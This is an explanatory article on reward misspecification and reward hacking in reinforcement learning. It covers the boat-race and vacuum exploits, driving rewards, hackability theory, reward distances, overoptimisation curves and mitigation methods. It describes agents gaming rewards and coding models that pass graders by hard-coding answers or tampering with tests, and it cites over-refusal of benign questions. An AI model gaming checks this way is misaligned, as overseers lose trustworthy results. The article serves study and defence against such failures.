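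DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The boat kept the points when it returned to where it had been. *AI Finds A Way* adds that the fault lies in the combination of reward and environment. The same reward might have produced a normal race if the targets had not reappeared or the course had lacked a lagoon.

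The pattern is older than deep learning. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle from 1998 that earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it. *AI Finds A Way* reports a later case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields regenerated, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemy.

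### Rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) found similar errors outside games, in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. For 10 of these, they reconstructed the reward function in detail, usually by writing to the researchers.

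One check on reward functions for driving compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. People agree that staying parked is better. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simple reward that fails this check. It adds 1 for each stretch of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash, so four stretches followed by a crash earn +3, while staying parked earns 0. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

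The numbers chosen for a reward can make it differ from what its designers want. One reward function published in 2019 gives up to 1 point per step for speed, with the maximum at 80 km/h, and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at 80 km/h add more than a crash takes away.

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favor a bad driving policy, because a policy can lead to several outcomes and the agent maximizes the average reward. Knox considers a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is right, but a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent would choose it over staying parked.

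Much of the difference comes from shaping, which means adding hints to the reward. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. Knox examined eight of these papers and found that none kept the hints separate from the true reward or used a recognised method for making them safe. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping. These were all research papers, so they don't show how companies train cars on the road.

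Discounting also makes the written reward differ from what designers want, in a way that is easy to overlook. Driving software often takes ten steps per second. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 23 seconds away counts for 10% of its full value, and one 46 seconds away for 1%. A bonus for arriving therefore has almost no influence on how the car drives at the start of a ten-minute trip. Knox recommends leaving out discounting when defining a task that has an end, even if the learning algorithm uses it internally.

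### Grading what a program can check

In its article on the boat, OpenAI blamed "imperfect but easily measured proxies", and the graders of coding models are proxies of this kind. Suppose a model is asked for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the grader runs it on three lists. A program that sorts properly passes, but so does one that recognises the three lists and returns stored answers. Adding tests makes this trick more laborious, but the function has infinitely many possible inputs, so any finite set of tests accepts some wrong programs.

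A faulty test can also reject correct work. If it checks for an error message with exact wording that the request didn't specify, an honest solution fails unless it happens to use that wording. Such a test can do more harm than an overly lenient one. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task, but if one passes by tampering with the test, training reinforces only that attempt.

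Mathematical proofs can be graded more strictly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. Storing the answers for three example lists would not pass as a proof about all lists. People still have to get the formal statement of the theorem right, because Lean can't check whether it means what the mathematician intended.

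Language models now write reward functions, and they can repeat the mistakes of human designers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies generated rewards that include extras such as penalties for standing still. These extras need not take the potential-based form, so they may change which policy is best. According to the paper, bonuses available at every step are more dangerous than a single bonus for a milestone, because they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. For example, if standing near an exit earns 0.1 per step and leaving earns 1, with no discounting, an agent with time to spare earns more by waiting before it leaves.

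### Patching the vacuum cleaner

Designers usually respond to an exploit by penalising it. In the one-tile example, the vacuum cleaner earned +1 each time it sucked up dirt, so it kept dumping the dirt and sucking it up again. The obvious patch is a reward of −1 for dumping. Over ten steps without discounting, the totals change as follows.

| Policy | Original reward | Patched reward | Intended objective |
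|---|---|---|---|
| Clean at step 1, then wait | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Suck and dump in turn | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then clean at step 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the patch, an agent no longer gains reward by repeatedly sucking up dirt and dumping it out. But an agent that leaves the floor dirty until the last moment now gets as much reward as one that cleans at once. The late cleaner also gets more reward than the agent that sucks up dirt and dumps it, even though the late cleaner does worse on the objective.

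If a clean tile has a potential of 1 and a dirty tile has a potential of 0, the patched reward for each action is the change in potential, which is +1 for sucking up dirt, −1 for dumping it and 0 for waiting. The changes cancel as they did for the robot in the doorway, except that the potential at the end of the episode need not be zero. For a tile that starts dirty, the total is therefore 1 if it ends up clean and 0 if it doesn't, whatever happened in between. The patched reward consists entirely of a hint, with no separate reward for the objective.

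Discounting fixes part of the problem. With gamma at 0.9, cleaning at step 1 still earns 1, while cleaning at step 10 earns 0.39, so the agent does better by cleaning early. But alternating between sucking and dumping earns 0.34, so it still ranks below cleaning at the last moment. The highest-earning policy is now the right one, but the others are still ranked wrongly, which matters if training stops before the agent finds the best policy.

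In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tried a similar repair on a trained agent. A robot on a grid of 25 squares was meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time. Its reward combined a sensor's count of squares that didn't look dirty with a potential-based reward for moving towards dirt or the bin. The robot could also cover dirt with a rug, so that the sensor no longer detected it. After training, the robot reached a sensor reading of 23 out of 24 without delivering any dirt to the bin.

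Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and another for still holding a piece at the end. The number of penalties equals the number of pieces the sensor counts as removed minus the number delivered, because every piece that disappears from view is under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's grip. This works only because Osei built the grid and could list every way for dirt to disappear. The new agent also trained on examples of cleaning without hiding dirt. It stopped using the rug, but it delivered only two of the four pieces within its 40 steps, and its sensor reading was again 23.

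## How can a reward function be checked against the objective?

Osei's robot ended with the same sensor reading whether it delivered none of the dirt or half of it. Osei could tell these outcomes apart because the simulation also counted deliveries. A designer who can calculate the intended objective, at least in a test environment, can compare the reward function with it directly. The strictest test is whether the reward function and the objective ever rank two policies differently.

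### Hackable pairs

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this test into a definition. Write J(π) for the average return of policy π. Two reward functions are a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the first score and worsens the second. A tie on either score doesn't count, and the answer depends on which policies the agent can choose from.

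In the one-tile vacuum cleaner example, whether the reward and objective are a hackable pair depends on which policies are considered. "Idle" scores 0 on both, and "clean and wait" scores 1 on the reward and 10 on the objective. If these were the only policies, the reward and objective would be unhackable. Adding "suck and dump in turn", which scores 5 on both, makes them hackable because it beats "clean and wait" on the reward but loses to it on the objective.

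A correlation can hide this reversal. Across the three policies, the correlation between reward and objective is about 0.19, which is positive because idling comes last on both. Without idling, it is −1. (Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition of reward hacking that starts from a correlation of this kind.)

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it dirty. Any plan that earns more reward than another cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, so the owner values it at least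 as much even if it leaves the kitchen dirty.

That changes if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Suppose plan A cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while plan B cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time. Plan A earns a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while plan B earns only 0.4 but is worth 1.4. The reward is now hackable, because a tiny increase in the chance of cleaning the attic can outweigh any drop in the chance of cleaning the kitchen.

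Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment with Markov rewards, if the agent can use any stochastic policy (one that assigns probabilities to actions), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either the two functions rank all policies identically, or at least one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on the fact that a return is a weighted sum:

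J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states s and actions a

F(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each weighted by its reward. Outside the two trivial cases, some change in the counts raises this sum under one reward function and lowers it under the other. An agent that gives every action some probability can make that change by adjusting the probabilities slightly.

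The theorem still holds if the agent can choose only from policies within a small margin of the best, or only from nearly deterministic policies, because both sets include policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them have different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One can find a partner by gradually changing the weights until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. The result covers the deterministic policies in a finite environment, since there are finitely many of them, but not language models in training, which choose each word with some probability.

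The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts reversals that training would never find and reversals that lose almost no true value. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but the pair of reward functions is hackable simply because a policy that would do so exists, with a high true value and a low dishwashing score. Hackability is therefore a poor predictor of trouble, and a designer also needs to know how much true value a mismatch could lose.

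### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The obvious way to measure a mismatch between the reward and the objective is to train an agent on the reward and see what it does. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

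Subtracting one reward function from the other isn't a reliable way to compare them either. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing how policies are ranked, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes differences that can't affect the best policy. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

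R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. This cancels potential-based shaping. If a designer raises the potential of state s by 1, for example, the reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions, which makes the scale irrelevant. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

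The vacuum cleaner example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the task never ends, gamma is 0.9, and the four possible transitions count equally. The table compares the objective with the original reward and with the patched reward, which penalises dumping.

| Transition | Objective | Original reward | Patched reward | Objective, adjusted | Original, adjusted | Patched, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
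| Dirty to dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.275 | −0.05 |
| Dirty to clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| Clean to dirty | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.225 | −0.05 |
| Clean to clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.225 | 0.05 |

The original reward's correlation with the objective is 0.58 before the adjustment and 0.10 after it. The distance after the adjustment is 0.67, nearly as large as for unrelated rewards. The exploit is also visible in the adjusted rewards, where making a clean tile dirty now scores higher than leaving it clean.

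The adjusted patched reward is a tenth of the adjusted objective, so the distance is 0. In an endless task with this discount, the patched reward ranks all policies in the same order as the discounted objective. The rankings differed in the ten-step episodes because the potential at the end wasn't zero.

### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the true return an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from training perfectly on the wrong reward is at most

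16K‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K is large if the sample of transitions rarely includes those that the best policies make. The bound shrinks to zero with the distance, even in environments nobody has tested, but it can be very loose. On a grid of 25 squares with four actions, sampling all transitions equally guarantees only that K is at most 2,500. With gamma at 0.9, the distance is then multiplied by 400,000 times the size of the rewards.

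The choice of sample also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward on transitions from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
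|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On the random and expert samples, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than a learned reward that trains a good agent does. The random agent seldom gets past the wall, and the expert heads straight for the goal. Only the mixture reaches the spot often enough to reveal the problem.

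EPIC doesn't take into account how the environment works, so it can register differences between reward functions that don't affect any policy's expected return. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so every policy's expected return is the same, but the EPIC distance can be above zero. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also remove this kind of difference, using the transition probabilities of a particular environment. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically in that environment.

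STARC distances also give upper and lower bounds on regret. If an agent switches to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high as its old one, the true return it loses, as a fraction of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. There is always a switch of this kind that loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. One STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

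Computing STARC distances exactly is practical only in small environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance was 0. The estimates were still in the expected order, with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops another distance for cases where few transitions are available, which, like STARC, has a bound on regret.

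### Low error, bad policy

Computing any of these distances requires the true reward. Designers who learn a reward from human judgements usually hold back some of the judgements and count how often the reward model agrees with them. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that agreement for language models' reward models often peaked at 60–75%. They point out that nobody had proved the common assumption that a higher reward-model score means better results in use.

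Even near-perfect accuracy on test comparisons doesn't guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that models with over 99% accuracy sometimes failed to do so, and attributes the poor results to the learned rewards rather than to a failure of reinforcement learning.

A reward model can do well on a test and still fail in training, because a test averages over a fixed set of examples while training pushes the agent towards the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 possible responses, the best of which is worth 10. It scores them all correctly except for one worthless response, which it gives 100 instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.01, but an agent that maximises the score will choose the worthless response every time.

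Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that low training error does not guarantee low regret. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related worst-case result for learning from a fixed dataset. For any learning method, some true reward forces a regret that grows with the square root of the error that even the best available reward model must make. Other things being equal, cutting that error by a factor of 100 reduces this part of the regret only by a factor of 10.

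Reward models for language models face the same shift between test and use. During policy training, the reward model scores the current policy's responses, which may be quite unlike those in a benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead for this reason.

A second reward model can catch some of these errors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) rescored its trained policies with reward models that were not used in training. When the training put most weight on harmlessness, the policies refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the new one gave them negative scores. But two reward models trained on similar data can share a mistake, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

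Regret doesn't show whether an agent did any good. Fluri and colleagues measure it as the shortfall from the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. On that measure, the vacuum cleaner that alternates between sucking and dumping has a regret of 0.5 whether the tile starts dirty or clean. If the tile starts dirty, the machine helps, because the tile is clean half the time instead of never. If it starts clean, the owner would have been better off without the machine. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it.

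### Comparing the reward with people's rankings

People who can't write down their objective can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to check a reward function before training. A person ranks some sample trajectories, the designer calculates each one's return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings match. Without ties, it is

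(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A coefficient of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete reversal. In Knox's driving example, the reward function ranked a policy that crashes 10% of the time above staying parked. Four options (a successful trip, staying parked, the risky policy and a certain crash) form six pairs. The reward function ordered five pairs correctly and only that one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

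Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the food-and-water task. Participants chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. Their average mental workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with inconsistent human rankings.

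A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the coefficient also helps people design a reward. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. This time a person had chosen the better landing in each pair of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because each group had five or six people. The work was still slow, taking 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without.

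The result depends on which trajectories people rank. For the vacuum cleaner, a person would rank "clean and wait" first, "suck and dump in turn" second and "idle" last. The original reward swaps the first two, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. If the sample leaves out "suck and dump in turn", the coefficient is a perfect 1.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, for instance by collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the food-and-water task, coefficients from 12 trajectories chosen this way correlated highly with those from 1,200. This is encouraging, but the task uses a grid of only 16 squares.

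### What no check before training can show

In a small environment that the designer fully understands, one can compute the best policy for a reward function and inspect it, as Booth and colleagues did with their participants' rewards. In other environments, checks depend on samples. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats a reward model as a black box can predict its effects only on transitions that occur in testing. Before training, nobody knows which transitions the trained agent will seek out, and a loophole may lie in a part of the environment that no earlier agent has reached.

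A check also can't show whether training will find a loophole that exists, because that depends on the algorithm, its settings and chance.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is best used to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and that designers should test the policy itself before deploying it. Designers can also look for signs of reward hacking during training. For *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma built six automatic detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. The detectors caught 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases. But two of the six compare the reward with a measurement of the true objective, which is not available when the objective exists only as human judgement.

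## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised hard?

Training on a flawed reward often helps at first, as it did before the vacuum cleaner learned to dump out the dirt it had sucked up. In such cases, performance on the designers' objective improves along with the reward, peaks, and then falls while the reward keeps rising.

This shape is a Goodhart curve, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of exams. Marks normally rise with knowledge, but students under enough pressure to get high marks may also cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

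### The peak in language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and scored its responses with the gold model.

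They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest reward wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted two simple formulas:

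best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets the initial rise and β sets how soon the reward model's errors begin to dominate.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can use the formula to calculate how many responses are too many. An illustrative case is α = 1 and β = 0.25.

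| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 responses takes about 150 times as much computation as choosing from 150, but the chosen response is no better than one chosen from six. The smaller reward model's own score rises from each row to the next, so the problem can't be detected from that score.

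Karwowski and colleagues note that the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. But the gold model was itself a neural network, so the experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. Anything people value that the gold model did not capture is absent from both.

### Why the objective turns

Gao's formulas only describe the curve. Karwowski and colleagues explain it using the visit counts underlying Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, these points form a flat-faced solid whose corners are deterministic policies.

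Suppose a robot can clean the hall, clean the bedroom or wait. The reward per step is 2 for the hall, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for waiting, but the owner values the hall at 1 and the bedroom at 2. The possible policies form a triangle with one activity at each corner. An untrained robot that chooses at random starts in the middle.

| Stage | Hall | Bedroom | Waiting | Reward per step | Objective per step |
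|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway to the edge | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| At the edge | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

From the middle of the triangle, the robot raises its reward fastest by moving time from waiting to cleaning the hall, while keeping its time in the bedroom the same. The owner gains too, because any cleaning is better than waiting. Once the robot no longer waits, its policy is on an edge of the triangle, and it can earn more reward only by moving time from the bedroom to the hall. This leaves the owner worse off, because they lose more from the bedroom than they gain from the hall.

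The same thing happens in larger environments, where the path can meet more faces. If the angle between the two reward functions is less than 90°, the first stretch always raises the objective. This angle, which is 60° in the robot's case, ignores differences that cannot affect how policies rank. The path has to turn at each face, and the objective may fall after the turn. Each stretch also yields less reward than the one before for the same amount of change, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that this makes later turns riskier. A smaller angle between reward and objective makes a harmful turn less likely but does not rule it out.

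Real training algorithms follow this path only roughly. In their experiments, Karwowski and colleagues controlled the strength of optimisation by adding randomness to the policy and gradually removing it. With this method, the curve has the same shape, but the objective peaks at about 1.15 instead of 1.33 because the robot begins to neglect the bedroom before it has quite stopped waiting.

To find out how often the objective falls, the researchers generated grids, cliffs, tree-shaped mazes and random environments, and drew random pairs of reward functions for them. One reward in each pair served as the objective, and the proxies were ten blends of the two, ranging from very similar to the objective to unrelated to it. The objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered 30,400 data points. In a typical run without a fall, the objective kept rising. The 19.3% figure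 is a poor estimate for real projects because it depends on how the researchers chose the rewards, and nobody designs a reward at random. But the experiments do show that the objective can fall even when the agent isn't cunning and the environment isn't badly made.

### Stopping before the peak

A designer who can't see the objective can't see the peak either, but the geometry gives a rule for stopping. The designer first estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the reward and the objective. Training stops when

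gain in return / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R-hat‖

where the distance is between points in the space of frequencies and ‖R-hat‖ is the size of the reward function, after removing what no policy can affect.

For the robot, ‖R-hat‖ is 1.41 and sin 60° is 0.87, so the threshold is 1.22. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. The stretch along the edge gains only 0.71, so training stops at the edge, where the owner is best off. If the designer were sure that the angle was below 30°, the threshold would drop below 0.71 and training would rightly continue, because no objective within 30° of this reward gets worse along that edge.

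The rule prevented a fall in every experiment by Karwowski and colleagues. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because training stops as soon as any objective within the angle would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ, which is easy to do when nobody has written down the intended objective.

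### Sudden drops in stronger agents

The robot's decline was gradual. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found sharper ones in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which compared agents of different strength on the same flawed rewards. They built proxies by hand for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and a video game, and sorted the flaws into three kinds:

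- misweighting, where the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration
- ontological errors, where the reward uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time
- errors of scope, where the reward measures only part of the world, such as the traffic on motorways but not on the side streets that feed them

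Pan and colleagues made agents stronger by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control or more accurate observations. Stronger agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, the true reward barely changed over a range of network sizes and then dropped steeply, which they called a phase transition.

In the traffic simulation, an agent rewarded for average speed learned to stop cars on the slip road from joining the motorway. Suppose nine cars travel at 20 metres per second while a tenth stands still on the slip road. The average speed of all ten is 18. If the tenth car joins and everyone slows to 15, the average drops to 15. Blocking the tenth car therefore earns a higher reward, although its driver never arrives. An agent too weak to hold the car back gains nothing from partly succeeding, so the behaviour appears suddenly when the agent becomes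 able to do it.

The corners of Karwowski and colleagues' solid are a second reason to expect jumps, here from changes in the reward rather than in the agent. Suppose the robot's reward for the bedroom were 1.99 instead of 1. Under full optimisation, the robot would still spend all day in the hall, scoring 1 on the objective. At 2.01, it would spend all day in the bedroom, scoring 2. A designer who tests one version therefore learns little about the other.

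Most of Pan and colleagues' proxies led to reward hacking, but they had designed the proxies to be flawed, so this result doesn't measure how common such flaws are. Their simulations have since become standard tests for remedies.

### Worse than where the agent started

Whether the robot is reward hacking depends on what its final behaviour is compared with. At the end of training, the owner is a quarter worse off than at the peak, but no worse off than with a robot that acts at random. The definition Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025 uses the second comparison. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sets out this definition in two parts.

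The designer picks a reference policy, an existing policy whose behaviour is acceptable. For a language model, this could be the model before reinforcement learning. A reward function is a proxy for the objective if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

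This definition depends on whether optimisation left the objective worse off than under the reference policy, whereas Skalse and colleagues' hackability depends on whether the reward and the objective rank any two policies in opposite orders. It also explains how a sensible-looking reward can fail, since the correlation covers only states that the reference policy enters. The result depends on the reference, however. With random behaviour as the reference, the robot's behaviour narrowly avoids counting as reward hacking. It would count if the reference were a robot that spends 40% of its time on each room and waits for the remaining 20%, because reward and objective are still positively correlated over what that robot does, and its work is worth 1.2 per step to the owner rather than 1.

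To prevent reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty during training. The agent maximises

J(π, R-hat) − λ√χ²

where χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. The strength λ is σ√(1 − r²), with σ the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty.

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty on actions. It compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in a given state and ignores where the actions lead. Suppose a robot moves around for 100 steps. On the first step, it can go through a door into a workshop, where it stays. On every step, it also keeps to the left or right, which doesn't affect where it goes. The reference policy takes the door 1% of the time and chooses sides by tossing a coin. The table shows two ways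 of changing that policy.

| Change to the policy | Time in the workshop | KL on actions, whole episode | √χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the door half the time | Up from 1% to 50% | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Always keep left | Stays at 1% | 69 | 1.0 |

The KL penalty is more than 40 times as large for the harmless habit as for moving into the workshop. The penalty on visits is larger for moving into the workshop, and a version that counted only states would be 0 for the harmless habit. The difference between the KL penalty and the penalty on visits matters most for agents that act over many steps. It matters less when a language model gives a single response to a prompt, because its choice doesn't lead to any later state.

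Gao and colleagues had already found that a KL penalty helped their language models little more than stopping training earlier would have. The penalty slowed movement along the curve but didn't raise its peak.

### Training for the worst plausible objective

The penalty on visits still relies on one proxy. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable objective that fits the known correlation.

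Their method starts by scaling the reward and the objective so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The objective then consists of r times the reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the reward. Nobody knows what is in the remainder, but it can hurt only to the extent that the agent changes what it visits. This gives a guarantee:

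true improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the new policy's average scaled reward. If the agent changes its visits only in ways the reward accounts for, χ² equals P² and the second term vanishes. Changes the reward doesn't account for weaken the guarantee.

The cleaning robot's reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the owner's objective when a random policy is the reference. In an example this small, only one other objective with the same average and spread has that correlation with the reward. It is the objective of an owner who dislikes having a robot in the bedroom and values the hall at 2, waiting at 1 and the bedroom at 0.

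| Policy | Reward | First owner | Second owner | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time on each activity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-thirds hall, one-third bedroom | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Hall only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The middle policy is the best choice for someone who doesn't know which owner the robot has. It is also where the stopping rule halted training. If the robot belongs to the second owner, caution lowers the reward by 0.67 per step, as the last row shows.

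Liu and colleagues' objective is similar to Laidlaw's, but its penalty weight rises more sharply as the proxy gets worse. After scaling, the weight in Laidlaw's objective is √(1 − r²), which never exceeds 1. The weight in Liu and colleagues' objective is √(1 − r²)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches 0.

| Correlation r | Laidlaw's weight | Liu's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
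| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.95 |

They tested the method in five simulated environments, where it consistently beat Laidlaw's in the worst case. It also had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative because the method is designed to maximise the worst case. A second version assumes that the objective is a weighted sum of known features. It reports the worst-case weights, so a designer can see which features would do the most damage if the reward got them wrong.

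Both approaches need a value for r, which a designer can't calculate without the objective. They also need accurate estimates of how often a policy visits each state. Neither approach gives any guarantee about states that the reference policy never visits, because an objective that fits the correlation could assign arbitrarily low reward there. An agent that stays close to the states the reference policy visits is therefore safer, but it won't discover solutions far from them.

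### Repairing the reward from comparisons

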